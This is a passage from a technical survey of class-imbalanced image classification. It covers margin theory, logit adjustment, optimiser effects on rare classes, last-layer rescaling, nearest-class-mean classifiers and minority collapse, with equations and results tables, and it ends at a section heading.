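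Let $S_k$ be the sum of the training features of class $k$. Without an offset, and as $d$ grows, the maximum-margin weight vector of class $y$ tends to

$$w_y = S_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k$$

This happens because the noise in any two examples points in almost perpendicular directions. Adding an example to its class's weight vector raises that example's own margin but hardly changes the margin of any other. To give every example the same margin, the classifier adds each one once, so a class with 500 examples contributes 100 times as many terms as a class with five.

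When the classifier compares a rare class $r$ with a common class $c$, the shares of the total cancel, and the outcome depends on $(S_r - S_c)\cdot x$. For a new input of the rare class, this score has an average of $a_r n_r/\sqrt{d}$, which comes only from the rare examples. Its random variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n_r + n_c}/\sqrt{d}$, because the noise in every training example contributes. The chance that the common class scores higher is therefore

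$$Q\left(\frac{a_r n_r}{\sqrt{n_r + n_c}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The next table works this out for five rare examples and a signal strength of 1. Its last column uses margins that Mor and Carmon tuned to the class sizes.

| Examples in the common class | Error on the rare class, equal margins | Error on the rare class, tuned margins |
|---|---|---|
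| 5 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 41% | 1.3% |

With equal margins, every extra image of the common class makes the rare class harder to recognise. Discarding 495 of the 500 common images would cut the error from 41% to 5.7%. With tuned margins, the extra images help instead. Tuned margins raise the error on the common class from almost zero to 1.3%, which is a small drawback here.

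The equal-margin error approaches 50% as the common class grows, so the classifier is in effect guessing between the two classes. Adding common classes makes this much worse. With nine common classes of 500 examples each, the rare class's score for a rare image has to beat nine noisy scores, and the same calculation puts the rare class's recall at about 1%. Tuned margins would raise it to about 98%.

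When the equal-margin classifier learns an offset, its error on the worst class tends to 100% as $d$ grows, whenever class sizes differ. This happens because the signal shrinks as $d$ grows but the offset, which favours larger classes, does not. Mor and Carmon saw this failure in simulations with 100,000 dimensions, even when the imbalance was very mild.

### From class sums to class means

The tuned margins come from a modified loss:

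$$\ell(y, x) = \log \sum_{j} e^{(s_j(x) - s_y(x))/\delta_y}$$

When training converges, the logit of the correct class exceeds every other logit by at least a margin proportional to $\delta_y$. Because $\delta_y$ divides the logits, its effect grows with them and lasts, whereas a class weight multiplies the loss and can become irrelevant as the weight vector gets longer.

Mor and Carmon's Theorem 4.1 gives the resulting weight vectors, under the approximation that the inner products between training examples equal their expected values. Without an offset, they are

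$$w_y = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\delta_i}{n_i\,\xi_i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[i = y] - \frac{1}{K}\Big) S_i, \qquad \xi_i = \|\mu_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i = y]$ is 1 if $i = y$ and 0 otherwise. The theorem does not mention class means, but a short derivation from it produces them. Without an offset, the margins that minimise the worst-class error are $\delta_i = \xi_i/\|\mu_i\|^2$. If all classes have the same signal strength, $\|\mu_i\|^2$ is the same for all of them, so $\delta_i$ is proportional to $\xi_i$. The $\xi_i$ in the formula cancels and leaves a factor of $1/n_i$, which turns each sum into a mean $m_i = S_i/n_i$. Up to a common scale,

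$$w_y = m_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i$$

The second term is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class whose mean has the largest dot product with the input.

This rule is close to a nearest-class-mean (NCM) classifier. Expanding the squared distance shows that NCM picks the class with the largest $m_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$. The two rules agree if the class means have equal lengths, but noise makes the average of a few examples longer than the average of many. If the classes also differ in signal strength, the best margins in high dimensions divide each mean by its signal strength, which is very hard to estimate from five examples.

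### Why offsets in the loss still work

The argument about class weights implies that the logit-adjusted loss should fail as well. For an example from a rare class with one competing common class that is $\rho$ times as large, the logit-adjusted loss with $\tau = 1$ is $\log(1 + \rho e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct logit's lead. When this loss is small, it is almost equal to $\rho e^{-z}$, which is what a class weight of $\rho$ would give. Mor and Carmon accordingly note that the logit-adjusted loss leads to the same maximum-margin classifier as plain cross-entropy after long enough training.

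In practice, the offset is much more useful than the weight. On CIFAR-100-LT, the logit-adjusted loss clearly beat ERM, while class weights did slightly worse. So the theory holds for the weights but not for the offset, at least for training of ordinary length.

One likely reason is that the offset acts before the loss becomes small. At $\rho = 100$, the gradient from a rare example stays above half its maximum until the correct logit leads by 4.6, whereas under plain cross-entropy it drops below half as soon as the correct logit leads. The rare classes therefore build a lead while the features are still forming.

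The drift that later erodes this lead can also be very slow. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple problem in which every class has a single input, at right angles to all the others. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $t$ is training time. The lead of the correct logit therefore grows only with the logarithm of $t$, and raising it from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. An offset of 4.6 is still large enough to matter at such leads. Real networks are more complicated, and Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of class weights fade within a few hundred epochs, but many training recipes also include an L2 penalty that keeps the logits from growing indefinitely.

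Training cannot undo an offset subtracted from the logits afterwards, but the offset must be large enough relative to the trained logits. Mor and Carmon found that, with equal signal strengths, the best offset is proportional to the class size, whereas Menon and colleagues use the logarithm of the class size. The best offset can outperform tuned margins, although tuned margins usually do better if the rare classes have the stronger signals. In the example with 5 and 500 training images, inputs from the rare class have an average score of +5 and those from the common class −500, in units where the noise is about 22. Moving the threshold from 0 to −247.5 leaves both averages 11 standard deviations away from it, so almost no errors remain. This works because the large class is easy to recognise, and inputs that do not resemble it can be assigned to the rare class. The offset does not help to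 tell two five-image classes apart, and the error for those stays at 5.7%.

### Tests on real images

Mor and Carmon's predictions were fairly accurate when they kept the features fixed. They took CIFAR-10 features from CLIP, left between 5 and 500 images in each class, and trained a kernel classifier, which draws curved boundaries in the feature space. The plain maximum-margin classifier had high error on its worst class, particularly with a learned offset, and the best margins were close to the predicted ones. The predictions were less accurate on MNIST and FashionMNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, where signal strengths differed between classes. In FashionMNIST, the class means were also far from perpendicular.

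The Gaussian model's predictions held only partly when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned all of CLIP for 1,000 epochs on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10. The main mismatch involved class-dependent temperature, a rival method that divides each class's logit by a number specific to that class during training. In some cases of the Gaussian model with three or more classes, tuned margins do well but this method does little better than guessing, whatever numbers are used. With CLIP, it did about as well as tuned margins, even on subsets that Mor and Carmon had designed to make it perform poorly. The offset proportional to class size did slightly better than the usual logarithmic one with ten classes, but worse with three and with four.

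Mor and Carmon's theory did correctly predict that class-dependent temperature would leave some training errors. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and a divisor of 1, while a competing class has a logit of 3 and a divisor of 4. After division, the correct class leads by 1.25, which satisfies the training condition. At test time the logits are not divided, so the wrong class wins by 3 to 2. Mor and Carmon suggest that the other predictions failed because the theory describes training that never ends and treats the features as fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them.

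A small experiment by Liu and Liu (2021), in *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective*, is harder to reconcile with the idea that large classes dominate small ones. They kept one CIFAR-10 class at 100 images and increased the other nine from 100 to 5,000 images each. If the large classes dominated, the small class's accuracy should have fallen steadily, but it showed no clear decline. The extra 44,100 images may have improved the features enough to offset the damage, which a model with fixed features cannot capture.

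Liu and Liu themselves point to similarity between classes. They replaced some of the largest class's images with blends of images from the largest and smallest classes, and labelled the blends as the largest class. Accuracy on the smallest class fell as they used more blends, even though the class sizes stayed the same. Mor and Carmon's model leaves out this kind of harm because its class means are perpendicular.

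### How the optimiser affects rare classes

The dominance of large classes begins with the first training step. If a last layer starts with all its weights at zero, every class has probability $1/K$. The gradient formula in Kunstner and colleagues then moves each weight vector in the direction

$$S_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_j$$

Mor and Carmon found this same vector at the end of training, so in their model gradient descent both starts and ends in the direction that large classes dominate.

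The speed of learning also depends on class size. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a separate quadratic loss for each class, weighted by class frequency. With a step size of 1, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error for a class that makes up 50% of the data, but only 5% for a class that makes up 0.5%. A larger step size cannot solve this, because training would become unstable on the common class first.

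Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Sign descent, a simpler related method, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the problem with one input per class, sign descent reduces the loss of every class at the same exponential rate, however rare the class is.

Kunstner and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network trained on handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to the ten original classes, so that each group held half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. They used the whole training set at every step, so the slow progress was not caused by batches without rare images.

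Muon, a newer optimiser, splits the gradient of each weight matrix into perpendicular components and takes a step of equal size along each one. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version on normally distributed classes with perpendicular means, a setup much like Mor and Carmon's but with a squared loss. In this setup, each component corresponds to one class. Gradient descent starts learning each class at a speed proportional to its frequency, whereas simplified Muon learns all classes at the same speed until each is learned. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 20, Muon had higher accuracy on the rare classes than gradient descent and sign descent, both with momentum, and similar accuracy on the common ones. Its advantage was greatest early in training.

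Muon beats Adam on rare cases in some experiments but not in others. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on facts about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. With every optimiser, the model learned the facts about frequent people almost perfectly. On rare people, Muon did better than Adam, and Adam did better than gradient descent with momentum. But when Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Adam was slightly more accurate than Muon on the worst group of examples.

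Work from 2026 suggests that the choice of optimiser matters more as the imbalance grows. *Softsign* (2026) reduces the ten CIFAR-10 classes to two and compares optimisers at imbalance ratios from 1 to 200. Gradient descent was best or tied for best up to a ratio of 5, but its results dropped rapidly from a ratio of 10, and a sign-based method did best from 100 upwards. In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026), making a small language model's training data more imbalanced raised a measure of the sharpness of the loss from 1.63 to 2.38 under Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 under Muon. Sharper curvature generally makes large steps less effective.

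Faster learning does not guarantee higher recall at the end of training. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) reports accuracy averaged over training on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. A version of Adam averaged 63.9% on the minority group, against 51.4% for gradient descent, but this average depends on speed as well as the final result. In Vasudeva and colleagues' model, gradient descent and simplified Muon eventually reach the same solution, so Muon's benefit depends on stopping early. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured training loss, and warn that fitting a class with few examples more quickly may mean overfitting it.

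## The view that the bias sits in the last layer and class means can replace it

Changing the loss or the optimiser changes the whole network. Kang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, because ordinary training already produces good features and the bias towards common classes arises in the last layer. In their account, common classes end up with longer weight vectors, so the classifier assigns them more of the feature space. If so, keeping the features and rescaling, retraining or replacing the weight vectors should be enough.

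### How a longer weight vector claims more space

Leaving out the offset, the logit of class $k$ is $\|w_k\|\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ therefore lies where

$$\|w_i\|\cos\theta_i = \|w_j\|\cos\theta_j$$

Suppose there are two features, the weight vectors point along the two axes, and the common class's vector is twice as long as the rare class's. The boundary then lies 63° from the common class's vector and 27° from the rare class's. Many networks set negative features to zero, so every input falls in the quarter-plane between the two vectors, and the common class gets 70% of it.

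Kang and colleagues found that, in a network trained on ImageNet-LT, the last layer's weight vectors were longer for larger classes. When they retrained that layer on class-balanced batches, the lengths became almost equal, with slightly longer vectors for few-shot classes. Kim and Kim (2019), in *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-LT. Early in training, the lengths had no clear relation to class size, but later the larger classes had longer vectors, and the differences were greater at higher imbalance ratios.

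Kim and Kim explain the pattern by the gradient of the loss on one example with label $y$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \|w_k\|} = \big(p_k(x) - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big)\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_k$$

Once the network fits its training data reasonably well, an image's features point roughly in the direction of its own class's weight vector. The cosine for that class is therefore positive and the gradient negative, so gradient descent lengthens the vector. For any other class that the image resembles, the gradient is positive and the vector gets shorter. A class with 500 images has 100 times as many examples that lengthen its vector as a class with five. Each rare example has a larger effect while the network still gets it wrong, because $1 - p_y(x)$ is larger, but this only partly offsets the difference in number.

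### Evidence for keeping the features

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which Kang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-LT with four ways of choosing images for each batch. With their original last layers, the networks trained with ordinary sampling, in which every image is equally likely, had the lowest mean recall, 44.4%. A scheme that moved gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling had the highest, 47.2%. But after the last layer was replaced, the features from ordinary sampling gave the highest mean recall of the four, so the weakness of ordinary training was in the last layer rather than the features.

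They also retrained different parts of a trained network. Mean recall was 49.5% when they retrained only the last layer, 48.9% when they included the last block of the feature extractor, and 46.3% when they retrained everything at the usual learning rate. This suggests that the features are better left unchanged, but it does not prove that they are good, because retraining a large network can overfit the few images of rare classes and make even mediocre features worse.

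A linear last layer seems to be enough, provided its boundaries are in the right places. Kang and colleagues replaced it with networks of two and three layers, which might do better if the features were good but poorly arranged. Mean recall on ImageNet-LT fell from 49.4% to 48.0% with two layers and 47.7% with three, and on iNaturalist it fell by more than five points.

Kim and Kim estimated how much a better last layer could reduce error. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, their ordinary network had an error of 29.7%. Rescaling its weight vectors once, after training, cut this to 21.4%. They then kept the same features and fitted a last layer to the test images, which gave an error of 17.8%. No real classifier could use the test labels, so this figure is an optimistic limit on what the features allow. Rescaling achieved about 70% of the reduction from 29.7% to that limit.

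The features are still worse than those learned from the full, balanced dataset, which gave an error of 6.8%. A new last layer cannot close the remaining 11-point gap. Some of that gap comes from having only a quarter as many training images, rather than from imbalance.

Later work found that a poor last layer can hide an improvement in the features. In *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*, Nam, Jang and Lee (2023) tested weight averaging, which takes the mean of a network's parameters at several points late in training and often makes the network generalise better. On iNaturalist, averaging raised mean recall from 66.52% to 66.65%, which is within the variation between runs. After they retrained the last layers of the networks with and without averaging on class-balanced batches, the gain from averaging was larger, from 68.33% to 68.66%. The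 ImageNet-LT results followed the same pattern. These gains are small, but they are hard to explain if the last layer was already using the features well.

### The nearest-class-mean rule, step by step

The nearest-class-mean classifier (NCM) needs one pass through the training images:

1. Run each training image through the frozen network and record its features $f(x_i)$.
2. Average the features of each class to get its mean, $m_k$.
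3. If the rule is to compare angles (cosine similarity), divide each mean by its length.
4. For a new image, compute its features and choose the class with the nearest mean, or the one at the smallest angle.

Kang and colleagues use either cosine similarity or the Euclidean distance to means of length one. Both pick the same class, because the squared distance to a mean of length one is $\|f(x)\|^2 - 2\,m_k\cdot f(x) + 1$, which is smallest for the mean at the smallest angle to $f(x)$. Normalising the new image's features as well doesn't change the result, since it multiplies every dot product by the same positive number.

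Without step 3, the lengths of the means stay in the expansion:

$$\|f(x) - m_k\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\,m_k\cdot f(x) + \|m_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class. Dropping it and dividing by −2 leaves a score that the classifier maximises:

$$s_k(x) = m_k\cdot f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$$

NCM is therefore a linear classifier like the softmax layer. Each class's weight vector is the class mean, and its offset is minus half the mean's squared length. Ordinary training can adjust each weight vector and offset freely, whereas in NCM the mean determines both.

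The offset removes the automatic advantage of a long vector. Suppose class A has its mean at (4, 0), class B has its mean at (0, 1), and a new image has features (1, 1). The dot products are 4 for A and 1 for B, so A would win without the offsets. The offsets are −8 and −0.5, which make the scores −4 and 0.5, so B wins. B's mean is also closer to the image's features, at a distance of 1 compared with 3.2 for A's. Lengthening a mean without changing its direction raises its score until the mean reaches the point along that direction closest to the image's features, and lowers the score after that.

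Sharma, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition*, use this link between weight and offset to explain why distance-based classifiers should be less sensitive to imbalance. A softmax layer can store the class prior in the lengths of its weight vectors, but in a distance-based classifier the offset counteracts any gain from length. On CIFAR-100-LT, they found that the lengths of softmax weight vectors followed class size. The lengths of the class means did not, although they still varied considerably. (They go on to train the prototypes, starting from these means.)

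### The link to linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method that models each class as a normal distribution and assumes that all classes have the same covariance. If this covariance is spherical, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and class $k$ has true mean $\mu_k$ and prior $\pi_k$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(k \mid x) = -\frac{\|f(x) - \mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\pi_k + C(x)$$

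where $C(x)$ is the same for every class. With equal priors, this is the nearest-mean rule again. With the training priors, the score to maximise is

$$\mu_k\cdot f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2 + \sigma^2\log\pi_k$$

NCM leaves out the last term, so it makes the same correction as logit adjustment. However, logit adjustment estimates what each class looks like from the trained softmax layer, whereas NCM uses the class means and assumes that every class has the same spherical spread.

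Any other offset amounts to an assumption about class frequencies. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Distance-Based Image Classification*, show that with unit variance, a classifier that scores classes by $m_k\cdot f(x) + b_k$ implicitly uses priors proportional to

$$\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2 + b_k\big)$$

The NCM offset makes all of these equal. Removing the offsets in the example above would amount to assuming that class A is about 1,800 ($e^{7.5}$) times as common as class B.

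Class size can still affect NCM because a mean of fewer images is less accurate. If the features of class $k$ have variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, the mean of $n_k$ images has variance $\sigma^2/n_k$. In ImageNet-LT, the typical error of a mean from five images is therefore 16 times as large as that of a mean from 1,280 images with the same spread.

### From adding new classes to correcting imbalance

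NCM became popular in image recognition because adding new classes took little computation. Mensink and colleagues worked with hand-designed image features, and used a set of 1,000 classes to learn a linear projection that made distances more informative. They then applied this projection to about 10,000 classes, for which they only had to compute new means. This took 3 or 48 minutes of processor time, depending on the size of the features, whereas training a separate linear classifier for each class took 9 or 280 days. But NCM was less accurate. With the larger features, the best NCM classifier put the right class first for 13.9% of test images, compared with 21.9% for the linear classifiers.

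Their results also show how much NCM depends on the features. On the original 1,000 classes, they counted an image as an error if the right class was not among the top five guesses. With the smaller features and plain Euclidean distance, the error was 68.0%. The learned projection cut it to 37.0%, slightly better than the 38.2% of the trained linear classifiers. A spherical spread described the original features poorly, but described the projected features reasonably well. When people apply NCM to a trained network, they rely on the network's own training, instead of a learned projection, to make the features suitable.

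In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) adapted NCM to networks that keep learning new classes. They noticed that when the features change, the weight vectors for older classes no longer match them unless training updates those vectors too. iCaRL avoids this problem by recomputing class means from stored images with the current features. It stores a limited number of images, shared equally among the classes seen so far, and chooses each class's images so that their average is close to the full class mean.

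Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained the network itself to work with class means. Each training step picks some classes, averages the features of a few images from each, and adjusts the network so that the features of other images from those classes lie close to their own class's average. They tested the network on 600 small classification problems, each with five classes it had not been trained on. With five labelled images per class, it was 68.2% accurate, compared with 49.8% for a nearest-neighbour method on features from an ordinary classification network.

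Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity, but cosine is a common choice for long-tailed data. The difference may come from how the features are learned. The network Snell and colleagues trained learned its features for the distance they used, while an ERM network learns features for dot products. Nam and colleagues measure the spread of ERM features by cosine distance for this reason.

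None of this work was about imbalance. Mensink and colleagues used 1,000 classes with between 660 and 3,047 images each, so they considered equal priors reasonable. iCaRL stores the same number of images for each class, and each training problem for a prototypical network also uses the same number per class. NCM can be useful in long-tailed recognition because the equal priors it assumes match the balanced test set, even though they don't match the training set.

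### Retraining or rescaling the last layer instead

Kang and colleagues compared NCM with three other ways to correct the last layer on the same frozen features. Classifier retraining (cRT) reinitialises the layer's weight vectors and offsets at random and trains them for ten epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. Each draw picks every class with equal probability, so it picks a given image from class $k$ with probability $1/(K n_k)$. If each epoch has as many draws as there are training images, ten epochs on ImageNet-LT use each image of a five-image class about 230 times and each image of the largest class about once.

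This repetition is risky when the whole network can memorise the repeated images, but with frozen features only the last layer can fit them. Class-balanced sampling changes the average loss in the same way as class weights, and the effect can fade in long training, though ten epochs may be short enough to avoid this.

Weight normalisation ($\tau$-normalisation) needs no further training. It divides each weight vector by $\|w_k\|^\tau$ and drops the offsets, whose effect Kang and colleagues found to be negligible. In the earlier example, where one vector was twice as long as the other, $\tau = 0.5$ moves the boundary from 63° to 55° from the longer vector, and $\tau = 1$ moves it to 45°, halfway between the two. Kim and Kim rescale by class size instead of vector length, multiplying $w_k$ by $(n_1/n_k)^\gamma$, where $n_1$ is the size of the largest class. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this lengthens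 the vector of a class one hundredth the size of the largest by a factor of about 1.6.

Learnable weight scaling keeps the direction of every weight vector and learns one multiplier per class:

$$\tilde{w}_k = g_k\, w_k$$

It learns the multipliers $g_k$ on class-balanced batches, as in cRT, while everything else stays fixed. The table compares the work each method needs, with counts for ImageNet-LT and a network with 2,048 features.

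| Method | What replaces the old last layer | Extra training | Numbers learned | Extra setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cRT | New weight vectors and offsets | Yes | About 2 million | None |
| τ-normalisation | Old vectors, divided by a power of their length | No | None | τ |
| Learnable weight scaling | Old vectors, each times a learned number | Yes | 1,000 | None |
| NCM | Class means | No, one pass over the data | None | None |

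The last column follows Kang and colleagues and slightly understates how many settings have to be chosen. The two methods with extra training still need a learning rate and a number of epochs, and NCM needs a distance. On ImageNet-LT, all four methods improved on the ordinary network's mean recall of 44.4%. NCM reached 47.3%, and the other three reached between 49.4% and 49.9%.

Learnable weight scaling did best of the four there, at 49.9%, although it can change only the lengths of the weight vectors. The directions that ordinary training found were therefore good enough to match a completely retrained layer. This strongly supports the claim about lengths, at least for networks trained this way.

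Weight normalisation is quick to apply, but its results depend on $\tau$. The best values on held-out images were 0.7 for ImageNet-LT, 0.3 for iNaturalist and 0.8 for Places-LT. In tests by Menon and colleagues, $\tau = 1$ did worse on iNaturalist than no correction. Rare classes have few images to hold out for choosing $\tau$, so Kang and colleagues also tried choosing it by mean recall on the training images. This lowered mean recall by at most 0.6 points on any of the three datasets. Learning $\tau$ by gradient descent lowered it by 1.1 points on Places-LT and did not lower it on the other two.

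Rescaling would be the natural correction for a different loss. Ridge regression fits a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others by minimising the squared error, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on long weight vectors. Mensink and colleagues give its solution as

$$w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} m_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the training data. Class size multiplies both the weight vector and the offset, so dividing the score by $n_k/n$ removes it completely. This works because squared error makes the scores estimate probabilities themselves, whereas cross-entropy logits estimate their logs and so need a subtraction instead.

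### Whether weight length causes the bias or only reflects it

According to Kim and Kim, class size affects weight length, which in turn affects the position of the boundary. Their rescaling experiment shows that changing the lengths moves the boundary and reduces the error. But this does not show that the lengths caused the error, since other changes that favour rare classes, such as subtracting the log prior, also reduce it.

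In a more direct test, Menon and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 100, with two optimisers and five runs each. Under gradient descent with momentum, weight length closely followed class size. Under Adam, length was either unrelated to class size or greater for the rarer classes. Yet the two optimisers gave comparable balanced error. A network can therefore do badly on imbalanced data even when its weight lengths don't favour common classes.

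Adam's rescaled steps probably explain the difference in lengths, because they let the weights of a rare class move about as far as those of a common class.

A small example shows how a last layer can favour a common class when all its weight vectors have the same length. Suppose that one feature has the value 5 for every image, a second indicates the common class and a third indicates the rare class. Let the weight vectors be

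$$w_{\text{common}} = (0.5,\ 1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{rare}} = (-0.5,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Both weight vectors have length 1.12. The first feature adds 2.5 to the common class's logit and subtracts 2.5 from the rare class's, so the common class starts with a lead of 5 on every image. That is close to the log of the imbalance ratio in ImageNet-LT. Dividing both vectors by their length does not remove the lead. If the rare class's first weight were −0.8, its vector would be longer than the common class's, and its disadvantage would be greater.

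Weight vectors can store an offset in this way whenever the features have a component that all images share. Features that are never negative usually have one, because their overall average is not zero. This may also be why Kang and colleagues could drop the separate offsets with so little effect. Menon and colleagues show that in the normal model with equal spherical spread, the class prior affects only the offset, not the weight vector. In a trained network, the weight vector may contain part of that offset, which may or may not make the vector longer.

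Menon and colleagues raise a further problem with equalising lengths. With two classes whose weight vectors are exact opposites, dividing the score by the length of the vector gives the distance to the boundary. With more classes, the distance to the boundary between $y$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot f(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

The boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their vectors, so making the vectors the same length does not necessarily move the boundary away from the rare class.

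The result with Adam undermines weight-vector length as a general explanation, but the last layer could still put its boundaries in the wrong places. The result matters most for $\tau$-normalisation, which uses length as a stand-in for class size. Menon and colleagues conclude that this method is ineffective against imbalance when the network was trained with Adam. Rescaling by class size avoids that problem, but it still has the problem caused by multiplying logits instead of adding to them. cRT does not use the old weight vectors.

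NCM does not either. In the example with the shared feature, both class means have the value 5 in the first position. For a new image, that position adds $5 \times 5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5^2 = 12.5$ to each class's score, so it does not affect which class wins. The lead of 5 disappears, whatever the lengths of the old weight vectors. The optimiser can still affect NCM's answers by changing the features, and therefore the class means.

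## The view that imbalance also damages the features

NCM discards the old weight vectors but keeps the features, which imbalanced training also affects. If training gives different rare classes similar features, or gives a rare class's training images different features from new images of that class, a new last layer cannot fully correct the problem.

### Neural collapse on balanced data

On balanced data, long training turns the softmax classifier and NCM into the same rule. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 for networks that they went on training after every training image had the right label. They called the pattern neural collapse. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, list its four parts:

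1. The features of all training images in a class converge to their class mean.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean, and the ratio of their lengths is the same for every class.
4. The network gives a new image the label of the class with the nearest mean.

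In the arrangement described in part 2, the cosine of the angle between any two of the $K$ class means is $-1/(K-1)$. The angle is therefore 120° for three classes, 96° for ten and just over 90° for a thousand.

Part 4 follows from parts 2 and 3. If every $w_k$ is the same positive multiple of $m_k$, the softmax classifier picks the class with the largest $m_k\cdot f(x)$. NCM picks the largest $m_k\cdot f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$, and the second term no longer matters because the means are equally long. So

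$$\arg\max_k\, w_k\cdot f(x) = \arg\max_k\, m_k\cdot f(x) = \arg\min_k\, \|f(x) - m_k\|^2$$

If a network collapsed completely on balanced data, replacing its last layer with class means would not change any prediction, even on new images. Any difference between the two rules must therefore come from imbalance or incomplete collapse. Ordinary training often stops well short of collapse. Fang and colleagues found angles between weight vectors ranging from 37° to 103° in two standard networks trained on the original ImageNet, whose classes differ only mildly in size.

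### Minority collapse

To study imbalance, Fang and colleagues replace the network with a simpler problem, the layer-peeled model. It keeps the last layer and treats the features of each training image as a vector $h_{k,i}$ that the optimiser may choose freely:

$$\min_{w,\,h}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \log\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h_{k,i}}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h_{k,i}}}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2 \le E_H$$

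The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ on the squared lengths replace the L2 penalty (weight decay) used in ordinary training. When all classes have the same size, every optimal solution shows neural collapse.

When some classes are large and the rest small, the angles between the small classes' weight vectors shrink as the imbalance ratio $R$ grows. At a finite threshold $R_0$, the angles reach zero. The vectors also have the same length, so the small classes then share a single weight vector, an effect called minority collapse. Fang and colleagues prove this collapse only in the limit of infinite $R$, and the finite threshold comes from solving the model numerically. The threshold is lower when the length limits are tighter. Length is limited, and using it to tell two small classes apart reduces the loss on only a handful of images.

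For any image, a network in this state gives all the small classes the same probability. NCM would not help, because in the model the means of these classes coincide as well. The best features for a class depend on the class only through its size and weight vector, so two small classes with the same weight vector have the same minimisation problem, which has one solution.

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction with VGG13, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Seven classes kept all 5,000 images and three kept $5{,}000/R$. The weight vectors of the three small classes became parallel close to the ratio that the model predicted, and they did so earlier when the L2 penalty was stronger. Mean recall over all ten classes fell as follows:

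| Imbalance ratio | Images per small class | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 500 | 80.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 64.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 61.8% |
| Infinite | 0 | 61.4% |

The network in the last row never saw the three small classes. Training on fifty images of each raised mean recall by only 3.1 points over that network, and training on five raised it by 0.4 points. If recall on the large classes stayed the same, recall on the small ones was about 10% with fifty images and 1% with five. At a ratio of 1,000, training accuracy was 99.96%, about what a network gets if it mislabels all 15 small-class training images. So the network had barely fitted those images, let alone overfitted them.

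But complete merging cannot explain most of this loss. In ResNet-18, a different convolutional network, the three weight vectors merged only at a ratio of 5,000, where each small class has one image. At a ratio of 100, mean recall was already within two points of its value without any small-class images.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues increased the large classes from five images to 5,000 while keeping the small classes at five. Recall on the small classes fell, in some cases to below 10%. Liu and Liu saw no clear decline in a similar experiment, but they stopped at an imbalance ratio of 50 and had only one small class, which therefore could not merge with another.

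Showing each small-class image $R$ times makes all the angles equal again in the model. On FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000, repeating images raised the recall of another network, VGG11, on three small classes from 17.0% to 30.5%. But Fang and colleagues tried repeating images 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times, and 1,000 never gave the best test accuracy. Restoring the angles is evidently not enough when a class has only five images.

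### The geometry when the network fits every image

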